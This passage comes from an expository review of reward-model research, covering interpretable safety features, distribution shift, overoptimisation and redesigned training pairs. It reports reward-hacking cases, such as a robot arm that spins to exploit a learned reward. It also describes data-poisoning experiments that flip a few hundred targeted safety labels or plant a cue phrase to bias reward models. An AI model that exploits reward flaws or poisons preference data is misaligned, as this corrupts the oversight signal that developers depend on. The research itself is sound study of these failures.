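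This design nearly separates the contribution of pretraining from that of the comparisons, because the feature directions come from web text and the weights come from preference pairs. However, preference training also changed the layers that feed the encoder. Replacing the pretrained encoder with a random one lowered the score on RewardBench 2 from 73.6 to 68.4, so the pretrained features helped, but a reward model could do fairly well without them.

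### Safety features and the pairs behind them

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, analysed ordinary reward models, built on Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and trained on about 102,000 safety comparisons. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on the reward model's hidden states, first for web text and then for the safety comparisons. For each feature, they added up its activations over all chosen responses, h⁺, and all rejected ones, h⁻, and computed

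s = (h⁺ − h⁻)/(h⁺ + h⁻ + C),

where the constant C keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o rated the features with the largest |s| for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 that received the top rating.

This selection is partly circular because the same comparisons trained the reward model, tuned the autoencoder and picked the features. Any feature that differs between chosen and rejected responses will get a large |s|, even if it doesn't affect the reward model's score. Filtering by GPT-4o's ratings removes features unrelated to safety, but it doesn't test whether the remaining features affect the score.

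Shi and colleagues' next experiment is less circular, because they trained new reward models and tested them on a separate benchmark. They ranked the training pairs by how much more strongly the chosen response showed the safe features and the rejected response showed the unsafe ones. They then reversed the labels on the top 5% and retrained. For comparison, they reversed the same number of labels on pairs selected at random or by the original reward model's margins.

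| Labels reversed | 1B model: safety | 1B model: chat | 3B model: safety | 3B model: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 89.4% | 94.9% | 89.1% |
| Random 5% | 92.8% | 84.1% | 93.9% | 84.6% |
| 5% by reward margin | 77.7% | 57.5% | 81.1% | 54.5% |
| 5% by safety features | 71.8% | 91.3% | 75.1% | 90.5% |

Reversing the labels of pairs selected using safety features lowered safety accuracy the most and did not lower chat accuracy. Reversing just 0.5% of the labels, about 500 pairs, lowered the smaller model's safety accuracy to 83.1%. When pairs were selected using GPT-4o-mini's ratings instead, reversing 5% of them left safety accuracy at 91.9%, so the reward model's internal features can be used to identify influential pairs that GPT-4o-mini missed when reading the text. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest safety-feature scores raised safety accuracy to 94.2% in the smaller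 model and 96.5% in the larger one.

Like the reversed refusal labels in Movva and colleagues' experiment, these results show that a few comparisons can determine how a reward model treats a contrast. They provide less evidence about the original model's internal workings, because the experiment changed the data and not the model's activations. In a small direct test, the team multiplied one safety feature's activation by five, which raised the chosen responses' scores by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 in 20 chat pairs. The score therefore depends on that feature, at least in this sample.

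Such features probably do not represent safety. One of them is active when a response refuses to help with something illegal. In one of the paper's examples, it is stronger in the chosen response, which refuses to explain how to rig online polls. In another, it is stronger in the rejected response, which refuses to help someone make an animated image from a cartoon for personal use. The feature tracks refusal, which is often safe but sometimes just unhelpful, so a reward model would need something else to tell the two cases apart.

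### Neurons that follow style

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) used 500 RewardBench examples to find the individual neurons whose activations correlated most strongly, positively or negatively, with each of five style features that a program can measure: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. When scoring a response, they set these neurons to their median values. Both responses in a pair then have the same activations at these neurons, so any difference in their scores must come from the rest of the network.

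The edits changed 1.7% of the neurons in a 2-billion-parameter model based on Gemma and 0.085% in a larger Llama-based one. The effects on accuracy were small. On RewardBench pairs where the better response was shorter, accuracy rose by 0.1 points in both models. On the hard part of RM-Bench, it rose from 45.7% to 47.6% for the Gemma-based model and fell from 49.8% to 49.0% for the Llama-based one. With a simple length penalty instead, the models scored 51.3% and 59.6% on the hard part, but their accuracy fell on the easy part, where the better response has the more favourable style.

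The edited reward models were better labellers than the unedited ones. They were used to choose the best and worst of five responses to each of 60,000 prompts, and policies were then trained on the resulting pairs. With the Gemma-based reward model, editing raised a Llama policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 37.5% to 41.9%. With the Llama-based reward model, the win rate rose from 37.8% to 39.5%, but less length bias cannot explain that gain, since the edited model chose the longer response slightly more often than before.

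Most of the neurons that tracked style were in the early layers. The exception was word overlap in the Llama-based model, which Shinoda and colleagues tentatively attribute to summarisation data in its training. They take the general pattern as a sign that reward models pick up spurious features through shallow processing. However, an ordinary language model probably also registers length and punctuation early on, so the same neurons may have existed before reward training.

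Surface features of this kind may also make scores unstable. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) hypothesizes that reward models reverse their preferences after harmless rewording because they rely on features that predict the labels but change easily with wording. It uses sparse autoencoders to separate these features from more stable ones.

### The missing comparison with the base model

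None of these studies shows what reward training added. A safety feature in a reward model could have come from the base model or from reward training. Telling which would require measuring the same features on the same responses before and after reward training, which no published study of reward models appears to have done.

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) left an instruction-tuned Gemma model unchanged and used published sparse autoencoders to find 256 directions that separated chosen from rejected responses. It then trained a small network on these directions, using about 1,000 pairs per task. The network predicted held-out preferences 94.4% of the time on a safety dataset and 93.6% on questions about truthfulness. Gemma therefore already contained the information needed for these judgements before any reward training, although its earlier instruction tuning may have put some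 of it there.

In the same study, accuracy was still 93.0% for safety and 90.7% for truthfulness when random directions replaced the selected features. The information seems to be spread widely across the hidden state, so high accuracy from a set of plausible-looking features is weak evidence that those features are special.

The tools for a full comparison exist. *SteerRM* (2026) applied autoencoders trained on the Llama 3.1 8B base model to a reward model and checked how well the autoencoders preserved the reward model's behaviour. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) swapped hidden states, one layer at a time, between a base model and its preference-tuned version, but the tuned model was a policy rather than a reward model.

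An experiment on reward models could start by training probes for correctness, hedging and refusal on the base model, using responses outside the preference data. The researchers would then use the same preference pairs to train a reward head on the frozen base model and to train a full reward model, repeat the probes, and compare how much weight each head gives to each probe direction. If pretraining supplies the features and the comparisons only set their weights, the probes should work about equally well before and after reward training. If reward training builds new features, the probes should improve, mainly for properties that differ within the pairs. Repeating the training with refusal held equal within every pair would test whether the model learns only the contrasts in its data. If it does, the weight on refusal should change only to the extent that refusal overlaps with features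 that still vary.

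## How reward models judge responses unlike their training pairs

Researchers can also find out what a reward model has learned by testing it under distribution shift, where the inputs differ from those it was trained on. Suppose a cue went together with the target value in the training pairs, but in the new pairs the worse response has the cue. A reward model that learned the cue will prefer that response, while one that learned the value will still prefer the better one.

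The recovery theorems guarantee correct scores only when the training comparisons connect the responses being judged. Failure on unconnected responses does not refute the theorems, so a failure under distribution shift does not settle the dispute on its own. If the base model determines the scores that the comparisons do not, the errors should reflect the base model's existing tendencies more than the contrasts in the training pairs.

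### Robots that learned the wrong reward

Nobody can write down the true reward for a chatbot's answers, so it is hard to show that a learned reward is wrong. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* by using simulated robots whose true reward is a known formula. They generated movements by adding different amounts of random action to an expert policy, and used the true reward to label pairs of movements. They then trained a small neural network on 52,326 of these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss, and trained a policy to maximise the network's output.

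A robot arm has to touch a target in Reacher, bring a spoonful of food to a person's mouth in Feeding, and scratch a spot on a person's arm in Itch Scratching.

| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success of policy trained on the learned reward | Success of policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

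The learned reward scored the failing policies higher than the successful ones, so poor policy training cannot explain these failures. In Reacher, it gave the failing policy an average total of 45.0 and the successful one 3.4, while the true totals were −42.7 and −5.6, respectively. Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification, where a learned reward has low test error but leads to bad behaviour when a policy optimises it.

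The Feeding result arose because the true reward depends on the distance between the spoon and the mouth, but the learned reward used the signed distance, which is positive on one side of the mouth and negative on the other. If x is the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, the true reward can be simplified to −|x| and the learned one to −x. In most of the training movements, the spoon approached from in front of the face, where the two formulas agree. For example, if one movement ends at x = 30 and another at x = 10, both formulas score the second 20 higher. But if the spoon ends 20 centimetres behind the mouth, the true reward is −20 and the learned one is +20, which is higher than the 0 it gives when the spoon is at the mouth. The robot did move the spoon towards the back of the head and even behind it.

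In Reacher, the robot folded its arm and spun. The reward model had correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach in the test pairs, but it ranked a folded arm spinning fast above both. Joint speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, so the network had learned a small positive weight on speed. Policy training then raised the speed far beyond anything in the comparisons. For example, a weight of 0.01 adds at most 0.05 to the score at speeds up to 5, but adds 5 at a speed of 500.

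Reacher's true reward does not depend on joint speeds or angles. When the researchers removed these distractor features from the network's input, the policy improved almost in proportion to the number removed. Accuracy on test pairs also rose slightly, which suggests that the comparisons contained some evidence against these features, but not enough to bring their weights to zero. In Feeding, removing distractors did not help, because the misleading feature was the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, which the true reward needs. The remedy there would be to add comparisons that include movements of the spoon past the mouth.

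In Itch Scratching, the policy failed for another reason. It still could not scratch after the researchers added data, enlarged the reward network, removed the distractors and made the labels perfect. It improved greatly when they gave the reward network an extra input indicating whether a scratch had just happened. The network could have computed this from its other inputs but apparently did not learn to. These reward networks started from random weights, without the features that a language reward model gets from its base model, so language reward models would probably fail in this way less often.

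Test accuracy was a poor guide to the resulting behaviour throughout. Some models with 99.5% accuracy on validation pairs led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5% accuracy that had learned from less data. Noisy labels made the mismatch worse. Compared with rewards learned from clean labels, rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward on the movements used for reward learning but further from it on the movements that the trained policies produced.

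Chance can also affect which feature a reward model learns. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built small grid worlds in which an agent walks to a goal carrying a glass of water. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops, so still water indicates success if the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there. Standard reward learning sometimes rewarded reaching the goal and sometimes rewarded still water, the spurious feature. In one version with lava on the grid, the average return over five runs was 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8. Five runs are too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs, but returns should vary widely if the comparisons do not determine which feature matters.

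### Shifts that separate following instructions from its correlates

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) reproduced the problem in a toy experiment that trained a language model as a reward model to pick the odd one out of five foods. In training, four of the five always came from the same category, such as fruit, so "not a fruit" worked as well as the intended rule. On lists built around other categories, the reward model often did no better than the 20% expected from guessing. A method that also used unlabelled lists from the new categories did learn the intended rule, so the language model could represent it, even though the labelled examples alone did not require it to.

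Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) ran the broadest study of this kind, *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, which covers 69 distribution shifts. For each shift, they trained a reward model on pairs from a source dataset and tested it on pairs from a target dataset. In every pair, one response followed the instruction better than the other. The main results are for LLaMA-30B, fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation.

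Many of the shifts from training to test data were large. After training on Python programming tasks, the reward model picked the better answer to 84% of US history questions. It had learned something that also applied to history, so the result cannot be explained by a narrow version of the contrast answer, in which the model learns only what distinguishes good code from bad.

Tests on other distribution shifts showed that reward models had not learned to judge whether a response follows the instruction. In ordinary training data, a response that follows the instruction is usually also accurate, helpful and typical of text on the internet. Clymer and colleagues wrote test pairs in which these properties favoured different responses. When the instruction asked for a wrong answer, reward models scored the accurate one higher. When a prompt gave an instruction and mentioned a $100 reward for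 disobeying it, they gave higher scores to blatantly disobedient responses. They also gave higher scores to responses containing common human misconceptions and reasoning errors. Larger models did better when the test data simply differed a lot from the training data, but on average they did no better on shifts designed to separate instruction-following from these other properties.

### The preference for probable text

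The reward models' mistakes had a pattern. Clymer and colleagues compared the models with a rule that needs no preference training and simply picks the response with the lower perplexity given the prompt. A text has low perplexity if a language model gives high probability to each successive word. The rule is close to the reward that Li and colleagues extracted from a language model's token probabilities.

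The reward model agreed with the low-perplexity rule, which picks the more probable response, on 70% of target pairs, but it picked the response that followed the instruction on only 66%. For comparison, two rules that were each right 66% of the time and made independent mistakes would agree on only 55% of pairs. Across the 69 shifts, the reward model's accuracy and the rule's accuracy had a correlation of 0.7.

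Question difficulty seems to explain little of the variation in how well the reward models generalised. Models trained on the target data reached nearly perfect accuracy on most of the datasets, and differences in their accuracy hardly correlated with how well the reward models generalised.

The contrast answer suggests another explanation, that reward models learned to favor low perplexity from their training pairs. The low-perplexity rule picked the better response in 78% of the source pairs for the large shifts and 67% of those for the other shifts, so it was a useful cue in training. If reward models learned the cue this way, they should share more mistakes with the rule when it had worked better in the source data, but the correlation was only 0.2. Clymer and colleagues therefore doubt that perplexity itself is the cue. They suggest instead that features common in pretraining text, such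 as a helpful or agreeable persona, are more salient to the model, though they describe their evidence for this as weak.

On this account, pretraining affects which features the reward model uses, and the comparisons determine which end of a feature counts as good. As Clymer and colleagues point out, the final layer of these reward models started from random weights, so swapping the labels would reverse the results. The case of "Love" and "Freedom" is different because reward models trained on the same pairs preferred different words depending on the base model.

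Clymer and colleagues collected 15 of the hardest shifts into a benchmark and tested seven training methods on it. The best was mass mean shift, which uses the difference-of-means direction described earlier for probes, but it scored near or below chance on 6 of the 15 shifts. Ordinary fine-tuning was more accurate than mass mean shift when the training and test pairs came from the same dataset, at 94% against 86%, but it generalised less well. The researchers chose these shifts partly because fine-tuning had failed on them, so the benchmark is somewhat unfair to fine-tuning and its failure rate does not measure how often reward models fail in ordinary use.

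### Newer reward models

LLaMA-30B dates from early 2023, and more recent reward models start from much better base models and learn from more carefully selected pairs. For these models, the closest measurement to the low-perplexity result comes from Fein and colleagues, who found a mostly weak link between rewards and the styles of particular language models. But their measure leaves out how probable a response is under language models in general, so it does not test for a general preference for probable text.

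More direct tests alter the inputs. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) transforms RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. The clearest case involves a flaw in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, in which the chosen response always gives its final answer in a box and the rejected one always gives it under a heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%.

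At least 22% of the pairs changed order because of formatting unrelated to correctness. If the model had relied on format alone, its accuracy would have fallen to nearly zero, so its scores must also depend a good deal on the solutions themselves. The test does not identify the source of the preference for boxed answers, because the flaw is in the benchmark and may or may not also be in the training data.

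Other transformations provide less evidence about contrasts. Adding typing errors or stray punctuation to both responses lowered accuracy, even though it favours neither response. Such failures probably come from unstable representations of unusual text. In a reward model that the team trained, paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 5 to 12 points, depending on the category, and the other transformations lowered it by 9 to 22 points. Training the model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores reduced the overall drop on the Chat Hard category from 16.6 to 8.7 points, but also lowered accuracy on the original pairs by 4 points. Even so, outputs produced with the help of the more stable model won up to 59% of comparisons with those from a standard reward model.

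Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared ten reward models in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*. For each of the 45 possible pairs of models, they selected the ten response pairs on which the two models' margins differed most. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged the 450 cases. A Skywork model built on Gemma 2 27B agreed with the judge 91.6% of the time. A newer Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B came last with 24.9%, although it ranked much higher on RewardBench 2.

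These figures measure how often each model agreed with the judge on pairs where two models preferred different responses. Exactly one of the two models can agree with the judge on each pair, and the ten rates average very close to 50%. The newer Skywork model disagreed with the judge on three quarters of its disputed pairs, but it could still be right on most ordinary pairs. The selection of pairs also depends on how the researchers rescaled the scores. They used each model's highest and lowest score, so a few extreme scores could change which pairs count as the largest disagreements. Still, the reshuffled ranking confirms that results on a fixed benchmark are a poor guide to how reward models perform where they disagree.

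### Explicit rewards and rewards implied by DPO

A policy trained with DPO implies a reward through the log-ratio formula given earlier. Developers can use this implicit reward to label new pairs without training a separate model. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared implicit reward models with explicit ones trained on the same data. The explicit model was better in 52% of experiments on held-out pairs from the training dataset, no real difference, but in over 90% on pairs from other datasets. The implicit models' accuracy fell by 3% on average and by at most 7%.

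Lin and colleagues also varied the prompts and the responses separately. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To change the responses, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but had newer Llama 3 models answer them. The implicit reward did worse than the explicit model in both cases. After two further rounds of training, a policy that used the explicit model to label its new pairs also did better, winning 13.9% of comparisons with GPT-4, against 11.1% for one that used the implicit reward.

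*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* later showed that the advantage depends on the kind of shift. Its experiments used both kinds of reward model, trained from six base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For the shift in wording, chat-trained models judged paraphrased or translated chat responses, and mathematics-trained models judged RewardBench's mathematics pairs. For the shift in domain, chat-trained models judged mathematics and code, and mathematics-trained models judged chat and code.

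| Training data | Test | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (UltraFeedback) | same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat (UltraFeedback) | new wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat (UltraFeedback) | new domain | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | new wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | new domain | 50.5% | 51.7% |

For chat-trained models, the implicit reward was ten points better on new domains, but the paper does not establish why. In the last row, both kinds of model learned to tell right from wrong mathematics solutions almost perfectly, yet were close to guessing on chat and code. The mathematics pairs had evidently not taught them a general idea of a good response, or at least not one they could apply elsewhere.

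This contrasts with the 84% on US history after training on Python. The target data may explain some of the difference, because the history questions had clear answers, whereas chat preferences are partly a matter of taste. The source pairs may explain more if they differed in fewer ways. The explicit model's 98.8% should also be treated with caution, because it comes from the RewardBench mathematics subset, where the answer's format gives away the label.

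### Overoptimisation

Policy training itself shifts the distribution of responses, because it makes responses that the reward model overrates more common, along with good ones. If training continues for too long, true quality often rises and then falls while the reward model's score keeps rising, which is called overoptimisation. Lambert points out that this isn't memorisation of the training data, since the policy does improve at what the reward model measures.

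Picking the highest-scoring of many responses favours those with large positive errors, whatever caused the errors. Suppose that a response's score is its true value plus an error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The highest-scoring of 16 responses then has an expected score of about 2.5, of which 1.25 is true value and 1.25 is error. With 1,000 responses, the expected score is about 4.6 and the expected true value 2.3. As the number of responses grows, the score overstates the true value by more, but the true value keeps rising. It falls only if errors are larger among the responses that the policy moves towards, or if increasing the error reduces true value. Both conditions held for the spinning robot arm.

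Gao, Schulman and Hilton established the standard experiment in 2022, as *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) recounts. A large "gold" reward model labels the comparisons in place of human judges. Smaller proxy reward models learn from these labels, and a policy optimises the proxy's reward. Because the gold model can score every response, researchers can see when optimisation stops helping. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, then declined. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the same pattern occurs in DPO and in methods that select among finished responses, and that it can appear before training completes one pass over the data.

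Aouad and colleagues asked how much the number of comparisons limits the gain. In their model, the true rewards of the possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let K be the allowed KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Then no policy can raise the average true reward by more than

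σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The first limit holds because a policy that stays close to its starting point cannot concentrate on the rare best responses. The second holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about the rest, so the policy can at best pick the top response among the relevant ones that were compared. With M = 300,000 and p = 0.01, the second limit is 4.2σ, and ten times as many comparisons would raise it only to 4.7σ.

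Responses in this model have no features, so there are no misleading cues, and their rewards are independent of one another. The limit therefore applies to every proxy, including one that makes perfect use of its data. Such a proxy would give each response its expected true reward given the comparisons. Aouad and colleagues' proof implies that the average score would then equal the average true reward, however strongly the policy optimised it. Limited data alone therefore makes the gain level off. The decline comes from proxies that give unjustifiably high scores to responses with little data. The pessimistic rule of Zhu and colleagues avoids this mistake.

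The experiment used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The researchers increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy achieved when picking the best of up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M itself. Log M explained almost as much, at 99.0%, but the predicted square root of log M fit the larger proxies better. The pattern also held when noise made about a third of the labels differ from the gold model's ranking.

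A close fit does not show that the proxies were free of misleading cues, because the fitted curve has two adjustable constants. A cue that reduced every proxy's gain by the same proportion would change the constants but leave the fit just as good. The number of prompts also grew from 2 to 1,000 as the number of comparisons increased, so the gains may come as much from the wider range of prompts as from the additional comparisons.

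### Telling the two kinds of error apart

Even a proxy with purely random errors would give its highest scores to overrated responses, so overoptimisation does not by itself show that reward models learn superficial features, though it is often cited as evidence that they do. Three observations help distinguish errors caused by the contrasts in the data from errors that any imperfect proxy makes.

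More pairs of the same kind reduce random errors, but they do not reduce errors from a contrast if the cue and the value also agree in every new pair. For example, a million more movements that approach from the front would leave the feeding robot's two formulas tied. The weight on speed in Reacher is closer to a random error, because the data contained some evidence against it, and more varied movements might have removed it.

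Random errors should also differ between separately trained reward models, so averaging the models' scores should cancel many of these errors. Errors from shared training pairs or a shared base model remain after averaging. Eisenstein and colleagues found that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, which suggests both kinds of error are present.

The most specific sign is the direction of the error. If a reward model represents only the contrasts in its data, researchers can predict before anyone optimises against it that it will overrate responses with more of whatever distinguished the chosen ones. The spoon behind the head fits this prediction. To test it on overoptimisation in language models, researchers could check whether the responses that a proxy overrates most, relative to the gold model, are rich in the features that predicted the training labels. Aouad and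 colleagues measured the size of the gains but did not analyse the overrated responses in this way.

Keeping the policy close to familiar responses limits both kinds of error, but not every method works. When Tien and colleagues penalized the policy for leaving the states seen in reward learning, performance got worse. The penalty relied on another trained network, which the policy also learned to exploit.

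A developer can also collect new comparisons from the trained policy, so that the next round of pairs includes responses the reward model overrated. In simulations with a gold model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimisation shrank from round to round as the reward models came closer to matching the gold model. The improvement began to level off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation always remained. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable approach, although it left the policy less room to improve.

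## What changes when the comparisons are redesigned

Collecting comparisons from a trained policy adds whatever responses that policy writes. Researchers can also redesign the pairs deliberately to test causally whether their contrasts determine what a reward model learns. If they do, breaking the link between a cue and the label should reduce the model's weight on the cue, and planting a new cue should create a bias towards it. The reversed refusal labels on LMArena showed that scores follow the labels. Other experiments change the responses in the pairs or the kind of judgement annotators give.

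### Responses borrowed from other prompts

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) separate how well a response serves its prompt from artefacts that influence the label but have nothing to do with the prompt, such as length or formatting. They prove that ordinary pairs do not always show whether artefacts influence the label. Their proof uses an artefact perfectly correlated with quality, as length was with correctness in the earlier worked example. A weaker correlation can also mislead. If 80% of the chosen responses are longer, a model that only counts tokens picks the chosen response 80% of the time.

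The robust reward model (RRM) method adds pairs that contain responses to other prompts. A response written for the prompt beats one written for a different prompt, even if annotators rejected the first and chose the second in their original pairs. Two responses to other prompts count as a tie. If the prompt is a question about tax, a short, mediocre answer beats a long, excellent essay about bees. The winners and losers in these new pairs come from the same pool of responses, so length does not predict which one wins.

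Liu and colleagues started from 700,000 ordinary pairs and trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model that reads both responses together and picks the better one. They then kept only the new pairs on which this model's probability was off by at least 0.2, and retrained on 2.4 million pairs in total. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Chat Hard improved most, from 51.5% to 65.6%, while reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The team suggests that artefacts matter less in mathematics and code. Some of the drop may also be harmless, given the formatting flaw in RewardBench's mathematics pairs.

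Length changed as the contrast answer predicts. In the original data, about 60% of the chosen responses were longer than the rejected ones. A policy trained on the ordinary model's choices wrote 2,416 characters per response, and one trained on the RRM's choices wrote 1,723. The RRM-trained policy also had a higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, at 52.5% against 33.5%. Leaving out the ties made little difference.

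The researchers also planted a cue by adding the words "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of a tenth of the chosen responses, then retrained both models. Each model picked the best of 8 or 64 candidates, some of which began with the same words. The RRM picked fewer responses with that opening than the ordinary model.

The paper argues that the added pairs remove any causal effect of artefacts on the label, but a model can fit these pairs and still favour longer responses. For example, a model could give every off-topic response a score of 0 and every on-topic response a score of 5 plus its length. It would get all the added pairs right, including the ties, and still prefer the longer of two on-topic responses. The trained policy's shorter responses suggest that the RRM did not learn this rule.

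### Editing one quality at a time

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method for creating the desired contrasts. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factuality, and rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The better of the two versions becomes the chosen response.

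In the earlier example with features for correctness, length and safety, a perfect edit gives the difference (1, 0, 0), and only the weight on correctness grows. Real edits are less clean. If correcting an error takes extra words, the difference might be (1, 0.5, 0), and the weight on length grows half as fast as the weight on correctness. Crome therefore also places the same two answers under an unrelated question and treats them as a tie. With m for the margin, the loss for a tie is

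loss = −½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)],

which is lowest at m = 0. Neither answer is correct for the unrelated question, but one is still longer, so the tie pulls the weight on length back towards zero.

The table compares Bradley–Terry reward models trained on UltraFeedback. Each cell lists the RewardBench accuracies (%) for ordinary training, RRM and Crome, in that order.

| Base model | Average | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
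|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.1 / 83.5 / 85.5 | 58.9 / 69.2 / 65.8 | 69.3 / 73.1 / 84.1 | 91.2 / 94.4 / 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7 / 78.2 / 80.8 | 46.3 / 59.7 / 58.7 | 68.0 / 72.4 / 78.9 | 79.4 / 82.7 / 88.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 65.5 / 67.0 / 72.5 | 38.3 / 49.3 / 53.6 | 50.2 / 50.1 / 60.0 | 79.3 / 73.4 / 83.5 |

Crome's biggest and most consistent advantage over RRM is on safety. With the two larger base models, it does slightly worse than RRM on Chat Hard, perhaps because RRM's pairs directly train the model to check whether an answer fits the question.

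Training on edited pairs alone did worse than training on edited pairs combined with any kind of tie that Srivastava and colleagues tried, which fits the idea that edits also change unwanted features. In their theorem, the error in the learned reward depends mainly on the number of real qualities and only logarithmically on the number of spurious features. But the theorem assumes ideal edits and spurious features that do not change when a quality changes, and the researchers note that making an answer clearer can change its length.

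Some of the improvement probably comes from the knowledge of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which made the edits, and not from the design of the pairs. Deciding what makes an answer less factual takes the same judgement that the reward model is supposed to learn. Among reward models that read both responses together, Crome's lead over RRM shrank from 5.3 points to 2.6 when the weaker Gemma 3 27B made the edits.

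Simpler edits avoid this dependence. *DynaCF* (2026) changes surface cues with fixed substitution rules and leaves the main content of the chosen response alone. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), which concerns preference training more broadly, inserts up to eight small blue diamonds into a response. Deleting the diamonds restores the original text exactly, so versions of a response differ only in their number of diamonds. Such edits isolate a cue, but researchers can use them only for cues they already have in mind.

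### Changing the network instead of the pairs

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes the reward model and leaves the comparison pairs as they are. Its model, CausalRM, splits the hidden state into two sets of numbers and computes the score from the first set only. A second output predicts the preference from the other set, and training adjusts the split to make that prediction fail. A decoder is trained to reconstruct the hidden state from both sets, and a penalty limits how much information each can hold. On datasets not used in training, average accuracy rose from 83.0% to 85.6% in mathematics and from 59.7% to 62.3% in dialogue.

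They also added the opening "Sure, here is the response:", this time to 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test pairs, 30% of both the chosen and the rejected responses had it. The ordinary reward model scored 59.2%, compared with 70.6% for one trained and tested on clean data. If the opening was added to each test response independently, exactly one response had it in 42% of pairs. A model that always preferred the response with the opening in those pairs, and judged the rest as usual, would score about 62%, which is close to the ordinary model's score.

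That result is strong causal evidence that a contrast in the pairs can dominate the score, but the recovery answer also predicts it. The opening appeared only in the chosen response in 64% of training pairs and only in the rejected response in 4%, so a reward model that reproduced the labels exactly would give the opening a margin of log(0.64/0.04) = 2.77.

CausalRM lost only 1.7 points, which is harder to explain. Nothing in its objective marks the opening as spurious. Training removes from the second set whatever predicts the preference, and the opening strongly predicts it, so the opening ought to end up in the first set, where it affects the score. An older method with the information limit but not the split lost 4.0 points. The limit therefore seems to account for most of the resistance to this cue, though it isn't clear why it would discard something so predictive. Yang and colleagues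 show that the method resists this cue, but its design doesn't guarantee that it would resist others.

### What minimal edits leave undetermined

A minimal edit isolates one feature because the rejected response copies almost everything else from the chosen one. This copying violates the assumption that guarantees a Bradley–Terry score exists, which is that the chosen and rejected responses are independent. A closer copy isolates the feature better but violates the assumption more.

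Edited pairs can still determine the scores without this independence, but whether they do depends largely on the labels. Suppose half the pairs improve only factuality, the other half improve only clarity, and the improved version always wins. Any positive weights on the two qualities would rank all these pairs correctly, so the pairs do not show which answer should win when one has better facts and the other is clearer. The trained model will still favor one, but its choice will depend on how many edits of each kind the developer happened to make.

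If people labelled the edited pairs and sometimes disagreed, their choices would show how much weight they give each quality. For example, if they chose the more factual version 88% of the time and the clearer version 73% of the time, the implied weights would be 2 and 1, so a more factual response should beat a clearer one with probability σ(2 − 1) = 0.73. Crome labels its edited pairs automatically, so the trade-offs between qualities have to come from the original comparisons, which it keeps in the training data. Edited pairs also tend to have similar hidden states, which makes their updates small.

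### Ratings and the strength of a preference

A choice between two responses does not record how much better the chosen one was. To test how useful that information is, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected ratings and preferences for the same prompts and responses. Annotators rated each response on a five-point scale, then chose between the two and marked their choice as slightly better, better or much better. When both responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Ratings, however, put responses to all prompts on a common scale.

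The team trained reward models from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. One trained to predict the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0% on RewardBench, and one trained on the choices with the ordinary loss scored 91.5%. Multiplying each pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference raised the second score to 92.7%. Training on the ratings first and then on the weighted choices gave 93.7%. These gaps are small (1.5 points is roughly 45 of the benchmark's 2,985 pairs), but they suggest the two kinds of judgement are complementary.

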